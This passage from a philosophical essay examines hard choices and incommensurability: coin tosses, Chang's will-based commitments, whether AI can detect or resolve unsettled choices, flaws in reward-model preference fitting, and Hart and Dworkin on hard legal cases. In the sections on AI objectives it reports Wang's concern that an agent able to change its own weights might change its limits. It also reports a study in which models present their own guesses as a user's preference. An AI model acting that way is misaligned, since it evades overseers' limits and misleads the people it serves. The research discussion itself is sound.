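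Courts are even less tolerant of coin tosses. Keren and Teigen describe a New York judge who tossed a coin to decide whether to send someone to jail for 20 or 30 days. The judge's critics objected that the method offended against society's commitment to rationality, not that the sentence was wrong. Michigan's supreme court publicly reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas.

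One objection to lotteries in these cases is that nobody answers for the result. A prisoner who asks why he got 30 days instead of 20 will learn only that the coin came up tails. The judge can still answer for the decision to use a coin, by showing that both sentences were proper and that no reason favoured either. An AI that drew lots between P and Q would need to show the same about the two futures. This is a form of accountability, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks judges should use their own judgement to choose the sentence.

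Another objection is that tossing a coin treats a serious matter as trivial. Elster answers this by distinguishing indifference from indeterminacy. A diner who doesn't mind whether she has fish or steak is indifferent. A doctor with one kidney to transplant and two patients who need it cares a great deal about both, but her choice is indeterminate if she finds the arguments for each equally strong. She can draw lots and still care about both patients, though the family of the one who loses may not see it that way.

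### Sharing instead

Sometimes resources can be split between the options. The town might build a small library and a small pool. Of the ten planets in the earlier example, five could go to familiar lives and five to new ones, for a total of 5 at every permissible weight. A coin toss that gives all ten planets to one kind of life also averages 5 but adds risk, since at a weight of 0.6 on familiarity it produces either 6 or 4.

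The AI in the story can't combine P and Q, but suppose it could offer a world that was half of each. Whether the deciders should want it depends on how well the halves work together.

| Half-and-half world's score for each value | Its total at every permissible weight | How it compares with P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Worse than both |
| 6 | 6 | On a par with both |
| 7 | 7 | Better than both |

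P and Q each total between 5.6 and 6.4, depending on the weight. Sharing therefore settles the choice only if the shared world is better than both futures at every permissible weight. If the shared world is only middling, the deciders can't rank it against P and Q either.

Sharing fails when a good is worthless in parts, like the baby King Solomon offered to cut in half. It can also fail because people need one another. Someone who lives for centuries will want friends who do the same, and a new emotion may mean little to someone if the people around them can't feel it. Taking turns has a similar problem, since five hundred years of friendship isn't the same as ten separate periods of fifty years.

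### What people think of coins

The philosopher Peter Schaber claimed in 1994 that we would toss a coin without hesitation between two exactly equal options, but would consider it inappropriate if they were only roughly equal. Chang holds that people should hardly ever settle a hard choice by tossing a coin.

Reuter and Messerli tested Schaber's claim by repeating their discount study with 146 people, changing the last question to whether tossing a coin would be an appropriate way to decide between the two original options. They counted a choice as hard for a person if the discount made no difference to their answer, and counted the original options as equally good if the person now preferred the discounted one.

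| Choice | Accepted a coin when the choice was hard | Accepted a coin when the options were equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 11 of 21 (52%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Events | 11 of 14 (79%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Courses of study | 15 of 29 (52%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most people accepted the coin in both kinds of case, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. The researchers got the same result when they asked about the coin before mentioning the discount. People's explanations showed that they understood the question. One person accepted the coin because neither option was better, while another rejected it because they refused to leave a major decision to chance.

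These results count against Schaber's claim, but the groups are too small to show that people treat the two kinds of choice alike. Across all three topics, 58% accepted a coin toss for hard choices and 65% for equal ones. With samples of this size, the true gap could be more than 20 percentage points. The options in the "equal" group also weren't identical. Reuter and Messerli expect more people would accept a coin toss between two yoghurts of the same type, where Schaber's contrast is most plausible, but they didn't test this.

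The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. When people imagined spending a year in one of two countries, 62 of 83 (75%) accepted a coin flip, compared with 39 of 78 (50%) when the stay was 25 years. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Keren and Teigen found much stronger resistance to tossing a coin when lives were at stake. They described a hospital with one free intensive care unit and two patients, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused the accident that injured them both. Of 61 students asked to judge the arguments, 59% said the cases for saving the two patients were equally strong. Of 58 other students, only 17% said the doctors should toss a coin, and 53% would have saved the man. In a similar case about a kidney, 53% judged the arguments equal and 26% would have tossed a coin.

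The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies asked different questions. Reuter and Messerli asked whether a coin would be appropriate, and a person can say yes even if she would rather decide some other way. Keren and Teigen asked for the most appropriate of three actions, so anyone who leaned slightly towards one patient didn't need the coin. Their students were also making a decision about strangers' lives rather than about where to live themselves. The choice between P and Q affects everyone for centuries, so Keren and Teigen's results are probably the better guide to how people would react to a lottery between the two futures.

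Some people let a coin influence serious decisions about their lives. For *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) set up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin, and collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. People assigned by the toss to make a change were about 25% more likely to report making one than people assigned to carry on as before. On important decisions, those assigned to make a change were also happier on average six months later.

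Levitt points out that people who are truly on the margin should do equally well either way, and he takes the difference as a sign that people are too cautious about change. His subjects were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and many never answered the later surveys. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of drawing lots when a choice seems balanced, because many of these people probably had a better option, at least for their happiness, and hadn't recognised it.

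None of these surveys could refute Chang, since most people may be wrong about when a coin is appropriate. But her point about stipulation shows only that a coin can't make one career better than another. Someone can still use a coin to decide which career to take up. Chang objects even to that, because a hard choice gives people a chance to settle on the option that best expresses who they are. Reuter and Messerli reply that people need to identify with important decisions, hard or not, and have little need to identify with a choice between tea and coffee. Their reply makes it acceptable to choose a drink with a coin, but it gives the deciders no reason to choose between P and Q that way.

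## Making a reason by committing to an option

Chang thinks the deciders can do better than pick a future or toss a coin. They can commit to one of the futures and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. She calls this a will-based reason, because only an act of will makes it a reason. Given reasons come from facts or desires that people don't create by willing. On her view, people can create will-based reasons only when their given reasons don't favour one option over the rest.

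### From given reasons to a commitment

Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, imagines someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist.

1. She weighs her given reasons. Philosophy would satisfy her intellectually, and the circus would thrill her every night.
2. After long thought and good advice, she is practically certain that these reasons favour neither career.
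3. She goes on deliberating, but now about which considerations to stand behind.
4. She puts her will behind the thrill of performing, which gives her a new, will-based reason to join the circus.
5. Her given and will-based reasons together may now favour the circus.

Chang's theory is meant to explain the third step. If the woman is sure that her reasons have run out, going over them again seems pointless, but it would be odd for her to pick a career as she would pick a tin of soup. Chang explains this by saying that the woman is deciding what kind of person to be. Dinner rarely matters in that way, though it might to a chef, so someone torn between chicken pie and roast squab can usually just pick.

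Chang argues that the fourth step does not count the thrill twice, because one fact can provide two reasons if they have different sources, just as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object. The woman could even stand behind something that previously had no bearing on the choice, such as her secret delight in wearing sequins.

She could also drift into a career because it is the easiest path or pleases her parents. Chang counts drifting as rational, but it creates no new reason.

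| What the woman does | Had her given reasons run out? | Does she end up with most reason to join the circus? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovers that she prefers the circus | No, they only seemed to have | Yes, and she had it all along |
| Picks the circus or drifts into it | Yes | No |
| Commits to the circus | Yes | Perhaps, because she has added a reason |

In practice, committing to an option is hard to distinguish from discovering a preference for it. Becoming a philosopher would have been a mistake if she discovered that she preferred the circus, but not if she committed to it. She may feel equally sure about the circus either way. So when people finish deliberating with a clear favourite, as they often do, this is only weak evidence that they have created a reason.

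Raz also gives the will a role. In his example, someone can't rank a banana, which is good for her heart, against a pear, which is good for her immune system, so she wills to have the banana. Chang objects that if this gives her most reason to take the banana, it does so by counting the banana's benefits twice, and she could just as well count the pear's twice. But Raz's view doesn't require her to have most reason to take the banana. He thinks the reasons for each fruit are enough to justify taking it, so on his view the will only has to get her to act.

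Ullmann-Margalit's "opting" is closer to Chang's "committing", because it also changes who the person is. But people opt only in irreversible decisions. In *Hard Choices*, Chang allows them to commit to a haircut, and to withdraw a commitment a moment after making it. The deciders could opt for Q and also commit to it, but if they later withdrew the commitment, they would still be living in Q.

### Why not any reason?

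One worry is that this makes reasons too easy to create. *Are intentions reasons?* (Broome, 2001) discusses this problem for intentions. Suppose the woman's reasons are balanced and she decides to join the circus. If her intention were itself a reason, it would tip the balance, and she would be required to join merely because she had decided to. This is the bootstrapping objection. Broome concludes that intentions aren't reasons and only require consistency, so someone who intends to join the circus must also intend to learn the trapeze or give up the plan.

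*The Normative Power of Resolutions* defends a power similar to Chang's by pointing to how people explain their actions. A friend doing yoga at six in the morning might say "because last night I told myself I would", and this seems a reasonable answer. But Broome can also explain why it seems reasonable, since the friend is carrying out an intention she hasn't given up.

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, agrees that intentions can't create reasons. Intending to treat the thrill as a reason would be a pretence if the thrill weren't a reason, and if it already were, the intention couldn't explain why. To commit is to will the thrill to be a reason, which she compares to stipulating what a word means. A teacher can make "glig" mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" by stipulating that it does.

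The comparison is awkward for Chang because she also argues that stipulation can't settle a hard choice. She can answer that stipulating that the circus is better leaves the woman's reasons as they were, while a commitment adds one. But people can give words meanings because words mean whatever people use them to mean, and it is much less clear that reasons depend on people in this way. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that powers to create reasons seem mysterious. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), she appeals to metaphysical grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it hold. That makes her claim more precise, but a sceptic will still ask why an act of will can ground a reason.

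The philosopher Gerald Cohen raised a moral version of the worry against a theory on which all reasons come from the will. On that theory, a Mafioso could apparently give himself a reason to murder a rival just by willing one. Chang replies that the Mafioso's given reasons already forbid the murder, so they haven't run out and he can't create a reason for it. Where given reasons have run out, they permit either option, so a commitment can't justify anything they forbid.

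That answers Cohen but not Broome, who finds it implausible that deciding could turn a permitted act into a required one. Chang can say that the requirement is mild, since people may withdraw a commitment whenever they like. But then commitments do little to prevent swapping down. People who have given up P+ for Q and committed to Q have most reason to refuse P, but only until they withdraw the commitment.

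### Why only under parity?

Chang thinks people should pick between equally good options and can only plump between incomparable ones, so on her view, only parity leaves room for commitment. But ties seem to leave room for it too. Someone choosing between two identical puppies could commit to one of them on the spot, and in a tie even the weakest new reason would be enough to decide the choice.

When two options are on a par, a weak reason isn't enough to settle the choice, because they can remain on a par after a small improvement to one of them. On the scores used earlier, P trails Q by 0.8 points when familiarity has a weight of 0.4. If a commitment to P is worth 0.5 points, the two futures are still on a par, and it has to be worth more than 0.8 points for P to win at every permissible weight. Chang accepts that will-based reasons don't always settle a choice, but something has to determine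 how much they weigh. If the will determines this, people can make any commitment strong enough to win, but if something else does, they may commit wholeheartedly and still not settle the choice.

Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, object to the restriction for another reason. People make promises, and groups make binding decisions in meetings, even when the options aren't on a par. Chang would say that, unlike her commitments, a promise needs someone to receive it and gives the promiser a reason because of a general principle about keeping promises.

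### Committing on behalf of others

Chang's examples are mostly about people shaping their own lives, but one is about a child. Two equally poor parents each have an only son, and each has sufficient reason either to keep him or to give him to a loving, wealthy family. One parent commits to the importance she attaches to her son and keeps him. The other commits to the wonderful life the boy would have with the wealthy family and gives him up. Chang also thinks institutions such as courts can create will-based reasons.

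The parents have the right to make this decision because they are parents, not because they have committed to anything. A stranger who felt just as strongly about the boy's future would have no right to send him anywhere. Commitment can therefore help people make a choice they already have the right to make, but it can't give them that right.

If the deciders commit to new experience, they give themselves a reason to choose Q, but they don't make Q better for anyone who will live in it. People born later can't take part in the commitment and may not share it. The deciders could tell them that both futures were justified and that somebody had to choose, but they could say the same after tossing a coin. The commitment therefore matters mainly to the people who made it.

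### Goodman's hard limit

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that if only a will can settle a hard choice, machines may be unable to settle one.

1. Some options are on a par.
2. Giving each option a number can't represent parity.
3. All machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything that matters to one number.
4. So AI can't resolve choices between options on a par.

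Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for jobs, 50 of the women and 30 of the men are qualified, and an algorithm identifies the qualified applicants perfectly. If it recommends exactly those 80 people, every qualified applicant succeeds, but women succeed more often than men. If it recommends 40 women and 40 men, the rates are equal, but it rejects ten qualified women and recommends ten unqualified men. Goodman thinks such definitions of fairness are on a par, so people must commit to one before anyone can build it into a system.

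The conflict between the definitions of fairness doesn't show that they are on a par. One may be better for a particular job, or where past discrimination has distorted the records. Goodman also relies on people's endless disagreement about fairness, but that doesn't show parity either.

The third step is broadly true of how developers train current models. They adjust a language model to reduce its prediction errors, and then usually to raise a numerical reward. But the finished model produces text, and needn't assign each option a number when it handles a choice. Natural selection also favours a single measure, the number of descendants left, yet it produced people who can't rank P and Q. As Wang points out, Goodman was writing before ChatGPT, and advanced language models can now call a choice hard and explain what favours each side.

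Goodman's premise fits systems that score their options as they act, such as the planning software in self-driving cars. His argument doesn't settle whether language models can commit to an option. He also claims that delegating these choices to AI would be wrong even if it were possible. That claim doesn't depend on objective functions, so it needs a separate argument about who should decide.

### Can an AI revise its own objectives?

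Wang doubts that current agents can recognise an unsettled choice, and argues that even if they could, they would be unable to resolve it. Wang calls this the resolution problem. Resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their aims and priorities. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but they do so under learning rules that people wrote for their own purposes.

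Whether this is true of current models depends on what counts as an objective. Developers normally fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so it doesn't retrain itself by thinking about P and Q. But an agent built on such a model takes much of its direction from text, including notes it has written. It could compare the futures at length, write down that new experience should come first, and follow that note in later decisions. To an observer, the agent would seem to have gone from having no preference to having one.

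Wang would say that the model is only playing the role of a decision-maker, because the objectives it weighs aren't its own. Even if it revised them, people would have designed the process by which it did so. But people don't design their own brains or upbringing either. Wang answers that a person's revisions don't usually serve a designer's purposes. This shifts the question from whether an AI can revise its objectives to whether it is independent of its makers, and an AI could revise its objectives without being independent.

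If AI agents can already revise their objectives in this way, developers have to decide how much revision to allow. Wang warns that an agent's goals could drift away from people's and become harder to interpret, and that some trade-offs may be for people to make. Developers could let an agent choose a weight only between 0.4 and 0.6. But Wang thinks this limited freedom may be hard to separate from full autonomy, and that an agent able to change the weight might find a way to change the limits.

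There are also reasons to allow it. Chang would have a machine stop and wait for a person, but a self-driving car in traffic can't. A random choice would be fast enough, but Wang notes that it breaks the link between an agent's internal state and what it does. If people ever want to hold an AI accountable for such choices, the AI may have to resolve them by deliberating. Wang calls wanting to hold an AI accountable a big "if", since most philosophers seem to doubt that AI agents can be accountable.

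### Whose commitment would it be?

Laitinen and Sahlgren object that robots have no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others should respect, so a robot's choice doesn't create reasons the way a person's promise or commitment does.

Laitinen and Sahlgren also doubt that people can commit on a robot's behalf. Designers could program the robot always to choose P over Q, but it would then not be treating the choice as hard, and an improved Q could reopen the question. For example, suppose the commitment adds one point to P, so that P beats Q at every permissible weight. When familiarity has a weight of 0.4, P scores 6.6 with the extra point, but the improved option, Q+, scores 6.7. They recognise that this is a problem for human commitments too. They also object that designers may lack the authority to decide in advance, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting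 takes place. Users could decide each case as it arises, but then the robot would not be acting autonomously.

An engineer can't easily check whether current models have a will. A model can write that it commits to Q and act accordingly, but Chang deliberately leaves "willing" undefined, so we can't tell from her theory what else to look for. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are wrong and an AI can commit, by committing it would create a reason for itself. The people who had to live in Q would have no new reason to accept it unless they had authorised the AI to decide for them, and then the AI's authority would come from their authorisation rather than its commitment.

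## Whether an AI can tell an unsettled choice from a tie

An AI has to detect that people's values don't settle a choice before it can commit to a future, toss a coin or hand the decision back. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this, and calls the difficulty the identification problem.

Agents with several goals usually handle them in one of two ways. Some add the goals up with fixed weights, so they always rank P against Q or report an exact tie. Others compute a Pareto set, which contains only the options where gaining more of one good means losing some of another. Wang describes researchers who used this method to study how far American hospitals should send donated livers. Sending livers further helps the sickest patients but adds delay and cost. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, plotted which ones were worse than another rule on every measure, and left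 the choice among the rest to policymakers.

A Pareto set helps narrow the options, but it doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be in the set, because only the second option includes cake. Similarly, a future that scores 8.1 for familiarity and 0 for new experience belongs in the set with P, which scores 8 and 4, even though P is better at every permissible weight. Tied options can be in the set too. *The Specification Trap* adds that the method only postpones weighing the values. When the system acts, it still needs a weighting, an arbitrary pick or a person's judgement.

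An AI could perhaps notice a hard choice by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the options, which engineers already measure. With two options, P and Q, the most even spread is 50% each. Wang replies that ignorance and ties also produce an even split. A model should split evenly between heads and tails because it can't predict the toss, and between two identical tins of soup because neither is better.

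An uneven split doesn't reliably rule out a tie either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios labelled A and B, which were sometimes identical. When they were, nine of the twelve models leaned heavily towards one label, scoring below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating the identical portfolios alike.

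### Fitting one score to people's comparisons

Training an AI on people's choices doesn't remove the problem. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating. Wang notes that the record of the choice is the same in all three cases.

Suppose developers collect 100 answers for each pair of futures. The raters choose P+ over P 90% of the time, because P+ is a slightly improved version of P. They split 50/50 between P and Q, and between P+ and Q.

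The developers use these answers to train a reward model, a program that gives every option a score. They then train the AI to score highly. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. If A's score is a and B's is b, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The best-fitting scores make the raters' answers most likely. With this formula, they also make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

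1. P+ won 90 comparisons against P and 50 against Q, which makes 140. Q won 100 and P won 60.
2. Q is exactly halfway between the other two, so we can set its score at 0, P+'s at s and P's at −s.
3. P+ leads P by 2s and leads Q by s. Its predicted wins add up to 140 when s is about 0.576.
4. At that value, the model predicts that P+ beats P 76% of the time and beats Q 64% of the time.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the developers collect ten times as many answers about P+ and P as about each of the other pairs.

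| Comparison | Raters | Model, equal numbers of answers | Model, ten times as many on P+ and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P+ over P | 90% | 76% | 88% |
| P+ over Q | 50% | 64% | 73% |
| Q over P | 50% | 64% | 73% |

The model underestimates the one real preference in the data and produces two others that aren't there. An AI that maximises the score will always choose Q over P, although the raters were evenly split between them. Collecting more answers in the same proportions does not fix this, and collecting more on the easy comparison makes the two false preferences stronger.

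Q ranks above P only because the developers included an improved version of P, which reduced P's wins. If they had included a slightly worse version instead, P would have gained those wins and ranked above Q. So the AI's ranking of the two futures depends on which third option happened to be in the data.

A different formula wouldn't help, because the raters' choices break a condition that every model with one score per option and independent random errors must meet. The condition, used in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), is that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. P+ beats P 90% of the time and P beats Q 50% of the time, so P+ should beat Q at least 90% of the time, but the raters chose P+ over Q only 50% of the time.

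Two rankings can fit the answers exactly. Suppose raters answer at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise use the order P+, P, Q or the order Q, P+, P equally often. They will then choose P+ over P 90% of the time, and split evenly between P+ and Q and between P and Q. Chawla and colleagues fit models of this kind, with several rankings and some random answers.

The developers could instead let raters answer that two options are incommensurable. Wang doubts that ordinary raters can distinguish this from being unsure or indifferent, and thinks that a small group of experts who can would not represent the public. But raters don't need the concept for the small improvement test, which only asks them to compare P+, a slightly improved P, with both P and Q. If P and Q were tied and raters made only independent errors, P+ would beat Q as often as it beats P, so a difference between the two rates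 can be evidence against a tie.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because raters' errors may not be independent. As with the pie and the sorbet, raters may be much worse at comparing different kinds of future than at noticing an improvement. If they make the same mistake about P as about P+, they could split almost evenly between P+ and Q even if P and Q were exactly tied. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such linked errors from several rankings.

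Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train an AI to align with the norms for its role rather than with preferences. Wang answers that those norms can leave choices unsettled too. For instance, a medical assistant should be both honest and kind, but its role may not determine how bluntly it should deliver a bad prognosis.

### Using several reward models

Wang suggests keeping the reward models but using several, each with a different permissible set of weights. Wang borrows the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury. If every model scores the same option highest, the AI prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the AI treats them as tied. If the models score different options highest, the AI reports that the choice is unsettled.

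The method gives the right results for the running example when one model weights familiarity at 0.4 and another at 0.6. Both models rank P+ above P. They rank P and Q differently, and still do when P+ replaces P.

Wang expects this to be slower and more expensive than using one model. It needn't be much slower when the score is a weighted sum of two values, because if the models at the two ends of the range of weights give the same verdict, every model between them does too. With more values, or with scores that a neural network has learned, the developers would need more models and could still miss a permissible ranking that reverses the verdict.

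The method also fits a weaker standard of rationality than completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps can be filled in to give a consistent complete ranking. Each of Wang's reward models is one way of filling them in.

Engineers use robust optimisation, which evaluates options over a range of weights, when they think one weight is correct but don't know which. A common version chooses the option with the best worst case. Here it selects P+, which never scores below 5.8, over Q, which can score as low as 5.6. This is a cautious way to choose when the correct weight is unknown, whereas Wang's method would classify the case as one with no verdict to find.

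Somebody still has to set the range, and a small change to it can decide the outcome. A company that wants its product to answer quickly has a reason to keep the range narrow, because the models will then disagree less often. Under Wang's proposal, developers choose two limits instead of one weight, which is still a value judgement. This is an improvement because the limits can be wide enough to include the weights reasonable people would choose, but the developers should publish them and be ready to defend them.

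Training many reward models on the same answers and checking where their rankings differ may not prevent this. The rankings can differ because of chance variation in training. With enough data, the models may all converge on the scores worked out above and rank Q over P, which reproduces the invented preference.

Disagreement can also come from confusion about facts, even when the quantities being compared are clearly commensurable, such as city populations. When Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two American cities had more people, several models answered as if they were switching between rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of fifty cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one it used most.

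Researchers can check answers about cities against the census, but for futures they can instead test whether the disagreement shrinks as the models get more data, better descriptions of the options and more time to reason. Errors should become rarer, but differences between permissible weights should remain. This test would not satisfy an epistemicist, who thinks some ignorance is permanent, but it would reveal the mistakes an AI could correct.

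### What forced choices hide

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models' preferences are complete, though most have used methods that can't detect a gap. The best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), asked 23 models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and to answer only "A" or "B". Larger models chose more confidently and more consistently, and the largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. *Utility Engineering* interprets the growing confidence as a form of emerging completeness.

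Confidence is a poor measure of whether an agent's preferences are complete. An agent that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but no confidence in its choices. An agent with many gaps in its preferences could still seem confident if it chose by habit. The low rate of cycles is better evidence that the preferences are ordered, but a model can avoid cycles even if it had no view about some pairs of options before being forced to rank them.

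When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. It consistently took the money when the offer was $10,000 and the car when the offer was $1,000. They conclude that answering "A" expressed indifference, and they find that counting such answers as 50/50 makes utility functions fit the models' choices much better. But an agent for which the choice was unsettled would probably answer the same way, since a large enough change settles most hard choices. If $3,000 and the car were exactly tied, $3,100 should have been enough to make GPT-4o take the money, but the example doesn't include an offer that close to $3,000.

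Buchanan and Foster's measure of completeness has a similar limitation. It is the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted letters. Most models score above 0.95, which shows that they follow the instruction to pick a letter. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that replies that it can't rank the portfolios from one that begins its answer with an asterisk, since both would get a lower score.

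Models behave very differently when they are allowed not to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" is often the right answer to such an abstract question, because values alone don't rank particular options, and the question doesn't describe any. But some Mistral models also gave neutral answers to nearly all of the paper's concrete dilemmas.

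The neutral answers seem to be informative. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the values it endorsed and the choices it made when forced to pick rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the researchers let it be neutral about values and excluded the comparisons where it was. Its forced answers about values had apparently included a lot of noise. But researchers who want a ranking have little use for neutral answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) left Claude out of part of its analysis because the model was too neutral to have consistent stated preferences.

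An AI acting for people also has to recognise gaps in what it knows of their preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. Ranking tea first, then coffee, juice and milk, for example, doesn't determine whether someone would prefer tea and milk or coffee and juice. In such cases all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained twenty. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

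Hosseini and colleagues found that models recognised unanswerable questions more often when one of the listed answers was that there wasn't enough information. On some questions, though, listing that answer also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it when the person's preferences settled the matter. These questions concern missing information, so they don't test whether a model can recognise incommensurability. But the results show that a model may fill a gap with its own rule and present the answer as the person's preference.

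Chawla and colleagues come closest to finding a structure like the one in the raters' answers. They made seven open models choose between jokes and between people whom a runaway car might hit, and nearly every model's choices violated the condition for having a single score. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B chose as if it had about five rankings, the most the researchers allowed for, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. But the models had to choose every time, and having several rankings can reflect confusion, as it did with Denver.

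None of these experiments included the small improvement test, and none covered the strongest models of late 2026. The test would be easy to run. Researchers could let a model answer that two options are tied, that it doesn't know, or that they are incommensurable (neither is better and they aren't tied), and then improve one option in small steps. A model that had called the options tied should change its answer at the first improvement it can detect. A model that had called them incommensurable should keep its answer through the first small improvements and change it once the total improvement is large.

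### Whether language models choose at all

Wang thinks a language model predicts text and only plays the part of someone deciding, with no stake of its own in the outcome. Wang would therefore not accept even a good result as proof that a model had faced a hard choice. Wang thinks the same of models that act as agents and could book the flight to Lisbon.

But an agent can choose without having a stake in the outcome. A travel agent who hates seafood can weigh a client's love of it against the cost of the hotel and choose Lisbon for him. A system that predicts text could also compare options, since it might need to do so to predict well. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could estimate how highly a model ranked an outcome from its internal activity, and that the estimates were better for larger models. This shows that the model contains information about the ranking, but not that it uses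 this information to choose.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the stricter standard that an account of a model's preferences should both explain the model's behaviour in different strategic games and match independent measurements. If an account met this standard, it would be hard to dismiss the model as playing a part, at least when predicting what it will do.

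Wang's case that AI can't identify hard choices is weaker for language models. The argument about weighted sums and Pareto sets applies to systems that optimise over a list of options, and Wang accepts that it may not apply directly to language models. Wang relies instead on the lack of any study showing that these models can tell incommensurability from a tie or from uncertainty. That is a good reason not to assume that they have this ability, but they still might.

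Wang adds that no such study could rely on behaviour alone, because recognising incommensurability takes reflection on the values involved. But models can write out their reasons. If a model called P and Q incommensurable, researchers could ask which weights it considered reasonable, work out from those how large an improvement to P should settle the choice, and see whether the model changed its answer at that point. A model that had only learned how philosophers write about Sartre's student would probably fail this test on options that no philosopher has discussed.

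## Hard legal cases: discretion or one right answer

Judges regularly decide cases that no lawmaker foresaw, and legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such cases have right answers. Suppose a town council banned vehicles from its park in 1950. Today a shop sends groceries across the park on a four-legged robot, and a resident sues to stop it. The robot has a motor and carries goods, but it has no wheels, makes little noise and moves at walking pace. A judge could know everything about the robot and the council's debates and still not know whether the ban covers it.

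The park rule comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he argued that a word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as roller skates and toy cars. People keep inventing things that are like a car in some ways and unlike it in others. The judge can't decide these cases by logic alone, because she has to classify the robot before she can deduce anything about it from the rule.

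In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart adds a second difficulty to Waismann's open texture, which is that lawmakers' aims are incomplete. By banning cars, the council decided that peace in the park mattered more than driving through it. It never considered whether peace also mattered more than children's enjoyment of electric toy cars, so it had no aim on that question for anyone to discover. When the toy cars arrive, somebody has to choose between the two interests, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

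Hart calls the judge's authority to make this choice discretion. She has to ask whether the robot is enough like a car in the ways that matter to the rule's purpose. She must give general reasons, and she can make new law only for the kind of case in front of her, so she can't rewrite the town's transport policy. Two judges could respect these limits and rule opposite ways on the robot without either making a legal mistake.

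The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the core is settled. He imagined a war memorial in the park made from a military truck in perfect working order. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it isn't clear that the rule should keep it out. As Schauer (2008) explains, Fuller was objecting to the idea that language alone fixes the core, and he disagreed little with the account of the penumbra.

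### The murderer's inheritance

In the 1880s, a real court in New York faced a problem like Fuller's. Francis Palmer, an elderly farmer, had left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, who was sixteen and feared that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. Elmer then claimed the farm, and Francis's two daughters sued to stop him.

In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Judge Earl admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, Elmer Palmer, but he ruled against him. Earl reasoned that the legislators could never have intended such a result, and that under a basic maxim of the common law no one may profit from his own wrong. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had laid down exactly how a will could be changed, and that the court was in effect writing a new will for the dead man and adding to Elmer's punishment. According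 to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, whose account draws on a recent book by William Meyer, most American courts at first rejected the decision, though its rule is now firmly established in New York law.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the case famous among philosophers in 1967, when he used it to distinguish rules from principles. A rule either applies or doesn't. If the law requires three witnesses to a will, a will with two is invalid. A principle has weight, and other considerations can outweigh it. Despite the principle that people shouldn't profit from their own wrongs, for example, someone who breaks a contract to take a better job may have to pay compensation but keeps the new salary. Dworkin argued that principles are part of the law. If so, a judge still has law to apply when no rule settles a case, and may not need discretion.

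Hart later accepted much of this. In a guide to the debate, Scott Shapiro quotes Hart's admission that he had made a serious mistake in not stressing principles, and his denial that he had ever thought law consisted only of all-or-nothing rules. But Dworkin still needs to show that the principles, taken together, favour one side. In *Riggs*, the maxim about wrongdoers favoured the daughters, while the principle that courts should apply statutes as written favoured Elmer.

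### Hercules

Dworkin's own theory of how principles yield an answer first appeared, as Stavropoulos (2017) notes, in the essay "Hard Cases". It describes an ideal judge called Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience. He might deal with the robot like this:

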